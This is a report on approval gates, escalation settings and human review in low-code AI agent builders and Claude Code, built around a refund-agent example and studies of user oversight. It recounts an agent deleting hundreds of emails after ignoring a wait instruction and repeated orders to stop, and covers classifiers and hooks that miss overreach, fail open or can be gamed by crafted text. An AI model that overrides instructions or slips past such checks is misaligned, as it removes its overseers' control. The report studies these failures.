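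Some of what looks like a model's own threshold comes from the harness, the software that feeds the model its information and runs its tool calls. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses for *AM-Bench*. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. That difference depends heavily on a single harness, but Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with Opus 4.7. When they moved it to another harness, it stopped correctly on 92% of the should-stop tasks, up from 79%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed. A model's published score is therefore only a rough guide to how it will behave in a particular low-code builder.

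Huang and colleagues also found that a model's caution doesn't make up for a missing instruction. When they left a restriction out of the instructions, agents rarely asked about it. The agents completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke the unstated restriction in about 95% of runs. If the shop's half page of instructions doesn't mention that expensive claims need a photograph, the agent probably won't ask whether they do.

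### When the platform changes the model

A support manager who chooses a model from a menu also chooses an escalation threshold, usually without knowing it. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* presents the choice between Claude models as depending on reasoning depth, quality, latency and cost, but not on how readily each model escalates.

The manager may not choose the model. Agentforce, Salesforce's agent builder, defaults to a mix of models that the company manages, according to Salesforce's *Supported Models*. Customers can select a specific model instead, and Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* advises them to test the agent thoroughly with it. An administrator can also change the model by accident. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot Studio, it made agents built on them switch automatically to an OpenAI model if an administrator turned Anthropic's off.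 An administrator who did this for data-protection reasons would change the threshold of every affected agent.

Routine upgrades have the same effect. Microsoft upgrades Copilot Studio agents automatically and lets customers keep the retired model for 30 days. For the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, it gave them a month to test and one 30-day deferral, according to a copy of the notice in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, published by the IT company itelio. Atlassian gave customers about two weeks to compare models for its Rovo agents and told them to expect "Nothing visible". Dust's *LLM Model Refresh* told customers that the switch from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 was already under way, with "no action needed". Glean, another builder, does more to help. Its *Model deprecation* promises an email that identifies the agents and steps that use a retiring model and suggests replacements.

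In a notice about moving some of its agents to GPT-5.2 (preserved in itelio's *Copilot extensibility*), Microsoft warned customers that behaviour "may vary slightly" but assured them that existing settings would continue to apply. That assurance is enough for an enforced rule such as the shop's $200 cap, but not for an instruction, which the new model may interpret differently.

"Slightly" may have been accurate in that case, because those agents had been running on GPT-5.1, and Liu and colleagues measured almost the same d′ and c for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was much larger, which can't be predicted from the version numbers.

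The threshold may vary from one request to the next. Itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how, with GPT-5.1, Microsoft's system began choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model for each request. In *Act or Escalate?*, extra reasoning changed how both models escalated, so Microsoft's system could treat two similar complaints about boots differently.

A month's notice is enough for the shop to run a few hundred old requests through both models, with payments disabled, and compare how many each escalates. That would show a large shift in the threshold, but not whether the new model escalates the right cases.

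## What do low-code builders let customers set, and what are the defaults?

A model that seldom stops for approval does less harm if the platform holds its actions anyway. Whether the platform does so depends on a setting, and the default differs between products. If the shop's manager builds the same refund agent in two products and leaves every setting alone, the $180 payment waits for a person's approval in OpenAI's workspace agents. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, if the refund runs as a workflow, the payment goes through without approval, because the option "Ask the end user before running" is set to No by default, according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*.

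UiPath, whose software automates office processes, has the person configuring an agent write a prompt describing when it should escalate, according to UiPath's *Escalations*. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* says that Agentforce's phone agents transfer any caller who asks for a person. BIK, a smaller customer-service product, has a similar rule, which the businesses using BIK cannot switch off, according to its *Escalation to Human Agent*.

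| Product | What the setting controls | Default | Who can loosen it | What decides when it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | Approval before the agent changes something in an app | Always ask | The configurer, for some apps | Software |
| Copilot Studio | Confirmation by the user before a tool runs | Off | Already at its loosest | Software |
| Copilot Studio | Handoff through the Escalate topic | A message, without a transfer | The configurer | The model |
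| Copilot Studio | Human review while the agent operates a computer | Requests go to listed reviewers | The configurer | The model |
| Agentforce Voice | Handoff on request | Immediate transfer | Someone with developer tools | The model |
| UiPath | Escalation to a colleague | None until the configurer adds one | The configurer | The model |
| BIK | Handoff on request or on signs of frustration | On | Nobody at the business | The model |

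Only BIK has a fixed minimum in the table, and it works only if a model detects that the customer is upset or wants a human. None of the rules about reaching a human would have stopped the $180 refund, because that customer got the money and never asked for a human.

### Who receives the request for approval

OpenAI's default is strict, but for some apps a configurer can use a custom setting to change it for specific actions instead of switching it off entirely. With that setting, the shop's manager could have let address corrections and order notes through while refunds still waited for a colleague's approval.

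Even when Copilot Studio's confirmation switch is on, it has a drawback for a shop, because the agent asks the end user to confirm. This makes sense in an employee's own assistant, since the employee knows whether an email should go out, and Microsoft recommends the switch for changes that an agent makes on a user's behalf. On the shop's website, however, the end user is the customer who wants the refund. That customer may notice a wrong order number but is unlikely to turn down money that the shop doesn't owe.

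Microsoft added something closer to a true approval gate to its public roadmap on September 1, 2026. Each tool in each agent would have a switch that pauses a call to that tool until a person approves or denies it, whatever the agent's instructions (Microsoft, 2026). The feature was in development, with general release planned for that month, and Microsoft gave no default. The person can also approve a tool for the whole session, so one click could end the case-by-case checks. The request appears in the channel where the agent runs, such as Teams, which suggests that the approver is again whoever is in the conversation.

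Creatio, which makes low-code business software, sends the request to a reviewer instead. According to Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*, a policy can cover one agent or every agent in the workspace. A workspace-wide policy would suit the shop better, because a single rule requiring approval for refunds would also apply to the next agent that someone in sales or marketing builds.

Copilot Studio agents can also use a tool that operates websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. The agent can email a human when it needs confirmation or more information. According to Microsoft, these requests normally go only to the employee who made the tool. The person who set the threshold therefore also decides the cases the agent escalates, and has to be available to do so.

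### What an administrator can hold fixed

Workspace agents were off by default for Enterprise customers when OpenAI launched them, so an administrator has to enable them. Administrators also limit which apps and actions agents can use, and decide which employees may run, build and publish agents. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) also describes workspace-wide limits on what a request can contain. If the payment app takes the amount as a separate field, an administrator could presumably block every refund above $200, whichever agent requests it.

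Those controls decide what agents can do, but not when they must ask first. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, an administrator can choose when the system asks before using an app, from "Always ask" to automatic approval of low-risk actions. For a workspace agent, the agent's builder makes that choice, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. An administrator who selects "Always ask" for the workspace could easily assume that it also covers agents. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that agents' own settings remain subject to workspace policies, so the administrator can still forbid refunds. But neither page describes a way to require approval for refunds in every agent.

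Permanent approval is another area where the rules are stricter for chat than for agents. An employee who gets an approval prompt in a work conversation can't choose a permanent "Always allow". The same employee can build an agent, set it to "Never ask" where the app permits, and share it with colleagues. OpenAI may reason that an agent has a narrower job than an open conversation and that its builder tests it first, but the person in a conversation is at least watching.

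OpenAI's defaults and oversight tools also depend on the customer's plan. New apps are generally off for Enterprise and education customers until an administrator turns them on, but on for customers of the smaller Business plan. Eligible Enterprise and education customers can also retrieve every agent's full configuration and a log of every change, so their administrators could search for agents that never ask for approval. A mid-sized shop on the Business plan would start with more apps available and fewer ways to check how its employees use them.

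A threshold can also change after the administrator has reviewed it. The order app might gain a new action, such as issuing store credit. OpenAI has administrators choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. Colleagues might also change the agent, because its owner can let a person or a group edit it. Editors can configure supported apps and publish new versions. Anyone who later joins the group gets the same rights, so the shop might need to check who can edit the refund agent as well as who built it.

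### How a customer reaches a person

Copilot Studio's Escalate topic lacks the transfer step only in agents created in Copilot Studio itself. Microsoft notes that agents created from Dynamics 365 Customer Service, its help-desk product, already have the step. Two support managers could therefore see the same topic in their settings even though only one of their agents can transfer a conversation to a colleague.

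Microsoft calls it an implicit trigger when the agent goes to this topic by itself. For an explicit trigger, the configurer adds a transfer step to another topic, so that the agent transfers, for example, every complaint it recognises as being about an injury to a colleague.

Copilot Studio marks a conversation as escalated when it reaches a transfer step. If an agent has no such step, its report could show no escalations even when customers repeatedly ask for a person, and a manager might well read that as success.

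Agentforce's phone agents have the opposite default. When a classifier detects that the caller wants a person, the system starts the transfer at once, bypassing any instructions the configurer wrote for such requests. Salesforce treats this as a limitation, because the agent can't take an email address or open a case first. Before the configurer can set conditions on transfers, somebody has to use developer tools to change a field in the agent's underlying settings. The configurer can then write, for instance, that the agent may transfer callers only after they give an email address. The instruction must contain the word "Escalation" in quotation marks, because the system recognises the action by that name.

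The change replaces an automatic transfer with an instruction that the model interprets. A caller who has no email address, or won't give one, may never be transferred unless the instruction covers that case. The technical step probably keeps many non-experts from making the change, which gives callers some unintended protection.

Even a customer who agrees to a transfer may not get one. Orbe, a new Agentforce user, reported on Salesforce's community forum that the agent finished its task, said it would transfer the customer and asked if that was all right. Replying "yes" or "ok" had no effect, but "escalate" worked. Another forum member blamed a rule that reacts only to explicit keywords and suggested adding confirmations to the instructions. That diagnosis is unconfirmed, but it would fit a classifier that looks for requests to speak to a human, since "yes" is such a request only in the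 context of the agent's question. Someone configuring the agent would have missed the problem if they had tested the transfer only by typing "escalate".

BIK's fixed rules transfer a customer who asks for a person, repeats the same question, uses aggressive language or keeps writing in capitals. A business can add up to three kinds of request that always go to staff, such as refunds or payment disputes. It can also choose trigger phrases and cap the number of messages the AI may send. The cap is the most dependable of these rules because software can count messages without understanding them, but it is also the crudest because it applies equally to a customer who is one message from a solution and one who is getting nowhere.

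### Why "confirm before acting" can fail

An instruction works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. In February 2026, Summer Yue lost many emails because OpenClaw, an agent Yue was running on a home computer, stopped following an instruction. Fortune (2026) identifies Yue as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved Yue's account and a screenshot of the exchange.

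Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent four messages, the first asking what it was doing and the last ordering it in capitals to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

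Yue, as quoted by Willison, says that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version. This happens when emails and earlier messages fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards some detail. Here the shorter version kept the task but left out its main condition, the order to wait.

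The shop's half page of instructions is somewhat safer than Yue's condition because a low-code builder normally stores the configurer's instructions separately and supplies them again with each request. Yue typed the condition into the conversation, and a condition that a colleague adds during a long conversation is just as exposed to compaction. OpenClaw later told Yue that it would record the request as a permanent rule. That would guard against compaction, but the model might still not follow the rule.

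An enforced rule, such as software holding each delete command until Yue clicked a button, would have paused the first deletion regardless of what the agent remembered. The messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness as the original instruction, because both were text for the model to interpret. A button that shuts down the program works regardless of how the model responds.

Yue's experience also shows that a manager who tests an agent on ten short complaints learns little about how it will handle a customer who writes forty messages and attaches the whole order history.

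### Rules that software only partly enforces

Like Fin's data-driven rules, some settings in other products look enforced but depend on the model. For Microsoft's agents that operate a computer, the configurer lists the reviewers, but the model determines when a request goes to them. Microsoft warns that the model may not send one when a person would want it to, and tells customers not to rely on the feature as a fail-safe. Removing every reviewer turns the feature off.

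UiPath's escalations are similar. The company suggests instructing the agent to raise a confirmation before it uses a particular tool. Software takes over only after the agent raises the confirmation. It sends the request to a chosen person or team, and the configurer has already decided which answers let the agent continue and which end the run. The configurer may also let the agent choose the reviewer. If the agent finds no valid reviewer, UiPath creates the task unassigned, so somebody has to notice it.

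To set an action constraint in OpenAI's builder, the configurer describes a restriction in plain language, such as sending email only to addresses at the company's own domain. The builder generates a rule from this description, and the configurer reviews it before it takes effect. The rule then limits what the agent can ask the app to do, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

The risk of misunderstanding now arises when the manager reviews the rule instead of during the conversation. Suppose the manager writes "don't refund more than $200 on an order", and the builder generates a limit of $200 on each refund. Two refunds of $150 on the same order would then pass. A non-expert might approve the rule because the number looks right. The constraint also covers only what the agent sends to an app, not what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a rule that stops the agent from searching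 email for "confidential" doesn't stop the app from returning an email with that word in response to another search.

Microsoft released a preview of a more general tool, called hooks, at the end of September 2026. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) explains that a hook runs a workflow whenever a given event occurs. The six possible events include the start of a conversation and an error, but only a hook that runs before a tool call can block anything. The shop could use such a hook to look up the amount of each refund and deny any above $100. The hook also returns a reason, which the model reads. If the reason tells the agent to offer a transfer to a colleague, the customer has another option after the refusal.

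A serious weakness of hooks is that they fail open. If the workflow crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable, the agent carries on as though the check had passed. Gomez considers this the right default for a conversational product, but reports that Microsoft advises against using a hook as the only safeguard for a critical rule. For payments, failing open seems the wrong choice. If the shop's check breaks, every large refund goes out until someone notices, whereas a check that failed closed would only make some customers wait. A cap in the payment system itself, such as the administrator's $200, would still apply if the hook failed.

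The contents of the request can also be unreliable, because, as Gomez points out, a user may have deliberately shaped the text that a hook evaluates. A rule that searches the agent's stated reason for the word "faulty" is therefore much easier to get around than one that checks the shop's own records.

### When software answers the request

Copilot Studio can also use a model instead of a human reviewer. In a feature called AI approvals, the configurer writes criteria, such as rejecting expense reports over $500 that lack a manager's prior approval. According to Microsoft, a model then approves or rejects each request and explains why. Configurers can add stages at which a person decides. Microsoft planned a general release for October 28, 2025, but postponed it, according to the notice that itelio reproduces. Under that plan, the configurer would also choose whether people could veto the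 model's decisions.

In its announcement, Microsoft promises fewer errors because the AI "follows your rules exactly". That is hard to reconcile with its warning that, in computer use, requests for human review depend on probabilistic model behaviour. In the expense example, ordinary software can compare the amount with $500. The model is more useful for checking the other half of the rule, for example by working out from an attached email whether the manager agreed in advance.

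A model can be a sound reviewer under the cost rule if someone has measured how often it is right on the cases it receives. But it may share the first model's weaknesses. If both read the same misleading complaint about the boots, the second may well approve the first one's mistake.

UiPath can store how a reviewer resolved an escalation and automatically resolve comparable cases the same way. This saves reviews, but it can loosen the threshold without anyone changing the settings. If a colleague approves the boots on day 41 out of goodwill, the agent might treat a claim on day 44 as comparable and pay it. That would in effect extend the returns policy, even though the colleague meant to decide only one case.

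### Approvals when nobody is there

An approval gate needs someone to answer it, but OpenAI's agents can start on a schedule, from a Slack message or at the request of another program. Microsoft is also extending how long its agents work without a new prompt. *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) announces Copilot Studio agents that carry work forward over time. It gives the example of an HR specialist who knows nothing about workflows or agent design, but describes an onboarding process and has the software help build it. Such a user could easily schedule an agent to run overnight without considering who will answer its approval requests.

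Products differ in what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In NinjaCat, a marketing platform, a scheduled run pauses and shows "Awaiting approval", according to the company's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)*. This is safe, but the work stops until somebody looks. Copilot Studio's computer-use agents also pause, then stop altogether when the deadline in the email passes. In the n8n template that Tang and colleagues found, the request goes to a manager. In Creatio, a request that times out counts as a refusal, and the agent continues without taking the action.

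Creatio's approach keeps one unanswered request from blocking everything else. But Creatio sends the agent a refusal whether a colleague has said no or nobody has looked at the request. The agent could then tell the customer with the split boots that the shop has turned down the refund. The shop would need to keep an unanswered request open for a colleague and tell the customer it is still pending.

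*What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) presents a sample program with explicit rules for when the user doesn't answer. It requests approval up to five times, waiting five seconds each time, and then denies the action, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." One denial holds for the rest of the prompt, so the model can't keep requesting approval until somebody gives in. The total wait of 25 seconds may suit a person at a keyboard, but for a refund requested at midnight, a shop would need a limit of perhaps ten hours and a colleague to check the queue in the morning.

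The alternative is to grant permission in advance. GitHub's cloud coding agent runs with every tool permission granted and shows no prompts, according to GitHub's *Hooks reference*. It works in a temporary, isolated computing environment (a sandbox), which limits the damage from many mistakes. A refund agent has no comparable protection, because the money leaves the shop's account as soon as the agent pays.

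OpenAI's help page for people who configure agents explains schedules and approvals separately, but doesn't explain what happens when a scheduled run reaches an "Always ask" action. If the run waits for approval, a manager who finds it stuck every morning will be tempted to choose "Never ask", and the strict default may then be lost for runs that nobody watches.

Unattended agents also need an account to act through. When an employee is present, the agent can use that employee's login and do only what the employee may do. In Slack, OpenAI's agents generally have to use a shared connection, because Slack can't pause the run while each user signs in. By default, Copilot Studio lets the person configuring an agent give it their own login. If the shop's manager may refund $1,000, an agent with that login can too, no matter who is talking to it, unless another limit stops it.

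Copilot Studio administrators can stop agents from using the logins of the people who configured them. Every tool call then requires a live user to sign in, and Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents will fail. According to the notice that itelio reproduces, the restriction is off by default and its general release date is August 25, 2026. It would ensure that someone is present, but not that anyone examines the action. The shop could hardly use it for refunds, because its customers have no login for the payment system.

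Dividing the work would suit the shop better. Overnight, the agent could read complaints, check orders and prepare refunds through a connection that can't issue payments. A colleague with payment rights could release the refunds in the morning. Customers would wait a few hours longer, and the shop would have to give that colleague enough time to read what the agent prepared.

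## How well do non-experts write and apply these rules?

Having a colleague release the shop's prepared refunds each morning makes the shop safer only if that colleague rejects the refunds that shouldn't be paid. People are often bad at this, including those who work with software for a living. They also tend to avoid writing rules that would decide cases without human review.

### One simulated day, three kinds of supervision

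*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent, using 113 participants in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They all supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

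One group of 34 people decided whether to allow or deny each action. In a second group of 44, a model reviewed each action and either let it run or passed the decision to the participant. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing whether the agent could act alone, had to ask, or could never act in each of four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these areas and ran automatically.

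The rule-writers blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for the group with model review. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

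The table shows the share of requests that participants approved for each overreaching action. For rule-writers, it covers only the requests that their own "ask" rules sent back to them.

| Action beyond the task | Decided on every action | Model review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
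| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Calling an airport to confirm a flight is not very alarming, and nearly everyone approved it. Without that row, the overall rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern holds.

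A more serious objection is that people who had banned something never received a request for it, so the last column is left with the more permissive participants. This cannot explain the overall result, because the blocking rates also count automatic refusals. Ten of the 35 rule-writers banned access to private information, but the agent still read the private messages of 19 of the 35 (54%), compared with 35% of the people who decided on every action.

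Better detection did not prevent all overreach in the group with model review. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants for approval, and they approved almost half of them, even though Yan had told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about.

### Why people choose "ask"

Most of the 140 rules left the decision for later, with 114 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 35 people, 16 chose "ask" for all four areas. Yan's reported times imply that choosing all four rules took about half a minute. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

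"Ask" is only as strict as the answer somebody later gives to the request. It blocks nothing by itself, even though it looks like the cautious middle option.

The areas were also too broad for a firm rule. Spending included both the ride, which the task called for, and the lounge pass, which it didn't, so a ban would have blocked a necessary purchase and an "allow" rule would have let an unnecessary one through. A limit on the amount, like the shop's $200 cap, would have been worse, because the necessary purchase was the most expensive. A $30 limit would have stopped the $35 ride and allowed the unnecessary $12 insurance and $25 lounge pass.

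Breadth doesn't explain everything, though. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they couldn't know in advance which actions would come up and "ask" kept the option open.

Some participants had firmer views than their rules suggest. Before the day began, Yan asked everyone about two examples from each area. In 22 cases, a participant who later wrote rules gave the same firm answer to both examples, either that the agent should act alone or that it should never act. Participants wrote the matching rule in only 11 of those cases. "Ask" rules later produced 56 requests for actions that the participant had said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. Seeing the details may have changed their minds, or they may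 have clicked without much thought, and the study can't show which.

People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. A shop manager's feeling of control over the refund agent is therefore little evidence that the rules work.

The rules reduced interruptions from 18 requests a day to an average of 10.9. Supervision, including the time spent choosing the rules, took 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference too small to be reliable. The time saved would probably add up over months of use, because people choose the rules once and benefit from them every day.

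Even a firm rule works only if it is applied to the right tools. Yan also built software that uses a model to assign tools to areas based on their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules covered. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced that only to 11%, because the model made some of its mistakes with high confidence. Such errors would affect a shop whose builder used a model this way to turn "never delete anything" into a list of blocked tools. They did not affect the comparison, because the simulated day used labels that Yan had checked in advance.

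### How much of this carries over to a shop

Yan randomly assigned the first participants to groups, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone because it was too small. These later recruits made up more than half of the 35 rule-writers. The gap between rule-writers and those who decided on everything was 25.0 points among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, so the later recruits did not create it. However, that estimate is based on only 16 rule-writers, and its confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

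The script is a bigger limitation. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day that wasn't their own, and approving the lounge pass cost them nothing. People paying with their own card might refuse more often. Overreach is also narrower than error. A person who approves travel insurance may want it, whereas a colleague who approves a refund outside the shop's policy is giving away the shop's money.

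The participants chose their rules from a menu and answered the requests those rules produced. The shop's manager instead writes half a page of instructions in plain language. If the manager writes "ask a colleague", the decision goes to someone else, who may not know what the manager was worried about. This could make the result better or worse, because a colleague who looks at the request afresh may be stricter than the manager, or may assume that the manager has already thought about such cases.

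### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

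A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve about 97% of them. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although a plan also gives a programmer more to disagree with, including the whole approach to the task.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on any computer.

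The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Someone who randomly refused 3% of requests, the rate for ordinary users, would have caught about 32. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a second model that judges each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

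People also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures come from real people, unlike the fatigue curve in Turan's simulation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, and the testers who reached 50 requests may be the ones who click quickly.

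If the shop's reviewer were this inattentive, escalation would lose most of its benefit. If a wrong refund costs $40, sending it to someone who catches 13.6% of errors reduces the expected loss only to about $34.60. The earlier calculation assumed a six-minute review, but Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they had to decide on every action.

### How far to trust the company's test

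The professional testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, so they had nothing of their own at stake and may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Programmers protecting their own work would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but their rate could be several times higher and still be well below 89%.

A support manager also reads requests in their own language, such as "refund $180 for boots delivered 41 days ago", whereas a tester reads computer commands, which can be dangerous because of a few characters. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions, refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. But seven of their 18 actions were overreach, while each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and rare errors may be harder to spot. Still, in Yan's model-review group, seven of the ten requests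 were overreach and people approved 46% of them, so showing people mostly doubtful cases doesn't guarantee that they will refuse them.

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, because programmers who answer fewer requests can leave Claude working for longer. The 89% also depends on which dangerous commands the test used. In March, Anthropic had tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

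A test that includes only dangerous commands also can't measure needless refusals, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The March figures are reassuring on this point, as the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work.

Data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so some of the difference may come from riskier jobs in the manual sessions. Another limitation is that a model did the grading.

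An outside company, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This outside testing addresses the concern about a company evaluating its own work, but only for the classifier. In these results, nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the human half of the comparison, and the case for replacing manual approval depends on the low human score.

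Anthropic qualified the claim in March, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Do people keep a strict default?

Many Claude Code users changed the original default. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

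Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command at all and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same permission. (It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.)

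These users wrote the opposite kind of rule from Yan's participants, who mostly chose "ask". This may be because Yan's participants made their rules before they had seen any requests. A programmer typically writes an allow-rule after repeated interruptions, when they are annoyed and no harm has happened yet. The shop's manager also chose "Never ask" after too many interruptions.

Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested people who configure agents for a business or measured how many companies keep a platform's defaults. Anthropic gives a few suggestive examples of business customers. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely. Garner Health used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Both companies reduced the number of requests, but Anthropic picked them as success stories.

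Tang and colleagues found a human approval step in 2.8% of the n8n templates they examined. These templates are closer to a business configurer's work than programmers' use of Claude Code is. But people building n8n workflows have to add an approval step, whereas the programmers using Claude Code started with approval and had to remove it.

Together, these figures suggest that customers keep lax defaults longer than strict ones. A strict default interrupts people every day until they change it, while a lax one gives them no reason to open the settings until something goes wrong. If so, more customers will loosen OpenAI's "Always ask" setting than will tighten Copilot Studio's confirmation switch, which is set to No by default.

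Business configurers might behave differently because a customer-service agent's requests may go to a colleague instead of the manager who wrote the rules. The manager then feels less of the annoyance and may leave a strict setting in place, while the colleague, who cannot change it, clicks through the requests. The shop's settings would look strict even though its reviews had become a formality.

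### Anthropic changes the default

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project generally need no review, and the classifier judges riskier actions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic chose both limits, which partly determine when a human hears about a problem.

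Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow-rules, including those that permit any Python program, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. The provider is tightening thresholds that its customers wrote because it believes many are badly written.

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for companies on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 7, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from August 14, which gave Team administrators who had not fixed a default a week's notice. Defaults that administrators had fixed stayed in force, and people who had already chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch.

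Anthropic kept auto mode optional for about six weeks longer for Enterprise customers and companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the change. On September 23, Anthropic still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise sessions. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that, within days, a new version of Claude Code made auto mode the default on every plan and through every provider. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with no exception for Enterprise.

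Enterprise administrators can still override the default by removing auto mode or by making manual approval the starting mode, although employees may then switch to auto mode themselves. An explicit rule that Claude must ask before using a particular tool still applies in auto mode. For administrators who did nothing, the update changed the threshold that had been in place in mid-September.

In an October 22 update to its August announcement, Anthropic said it would extend the change beyond programmers by making auto mode the default in most Claude apps the following week for individual and Team customers. Enterprise customers already have automatic review as the default in Claude Code. For the other apps, Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations, but it gave no date.

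The evidence for this wider change comes from coding. Anthropic says the data in its announcement are specific to Claude Code, but that the findings helped strengthen auto mode in all its products. An office worker who uses Claude to send emails and edit shared documents makes different mistakes from a programmer, so the 13.6% and 89% may both be wrong for that work.

Automatic review is also becoming a default for agents that businesses build. Since November 4, Claude Code's set-up guide for managed agents, which run on Anthropic's own service, has given a new agent's built-in tools a policy called "Judge risky actions" (Anthropic, 2026). The developer can opt out by telling the guide that the tools should run without asking.

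If that policy works like the classifier in Claude Code, it would suit a refund agent poorly. The March design checks whether the user has authorised an action, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It excludes the results that the tools return, which protects it from malicious text in them. But the user on the shop's website is the customer, so the classifier could treat the customer's clear request for the $180 refund as authorisation. The delivery date that makes the claim doubtful is in an order record, which the classifier doesn't receive.

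## How do contracts, responsibility frameworks and prices divide the task?

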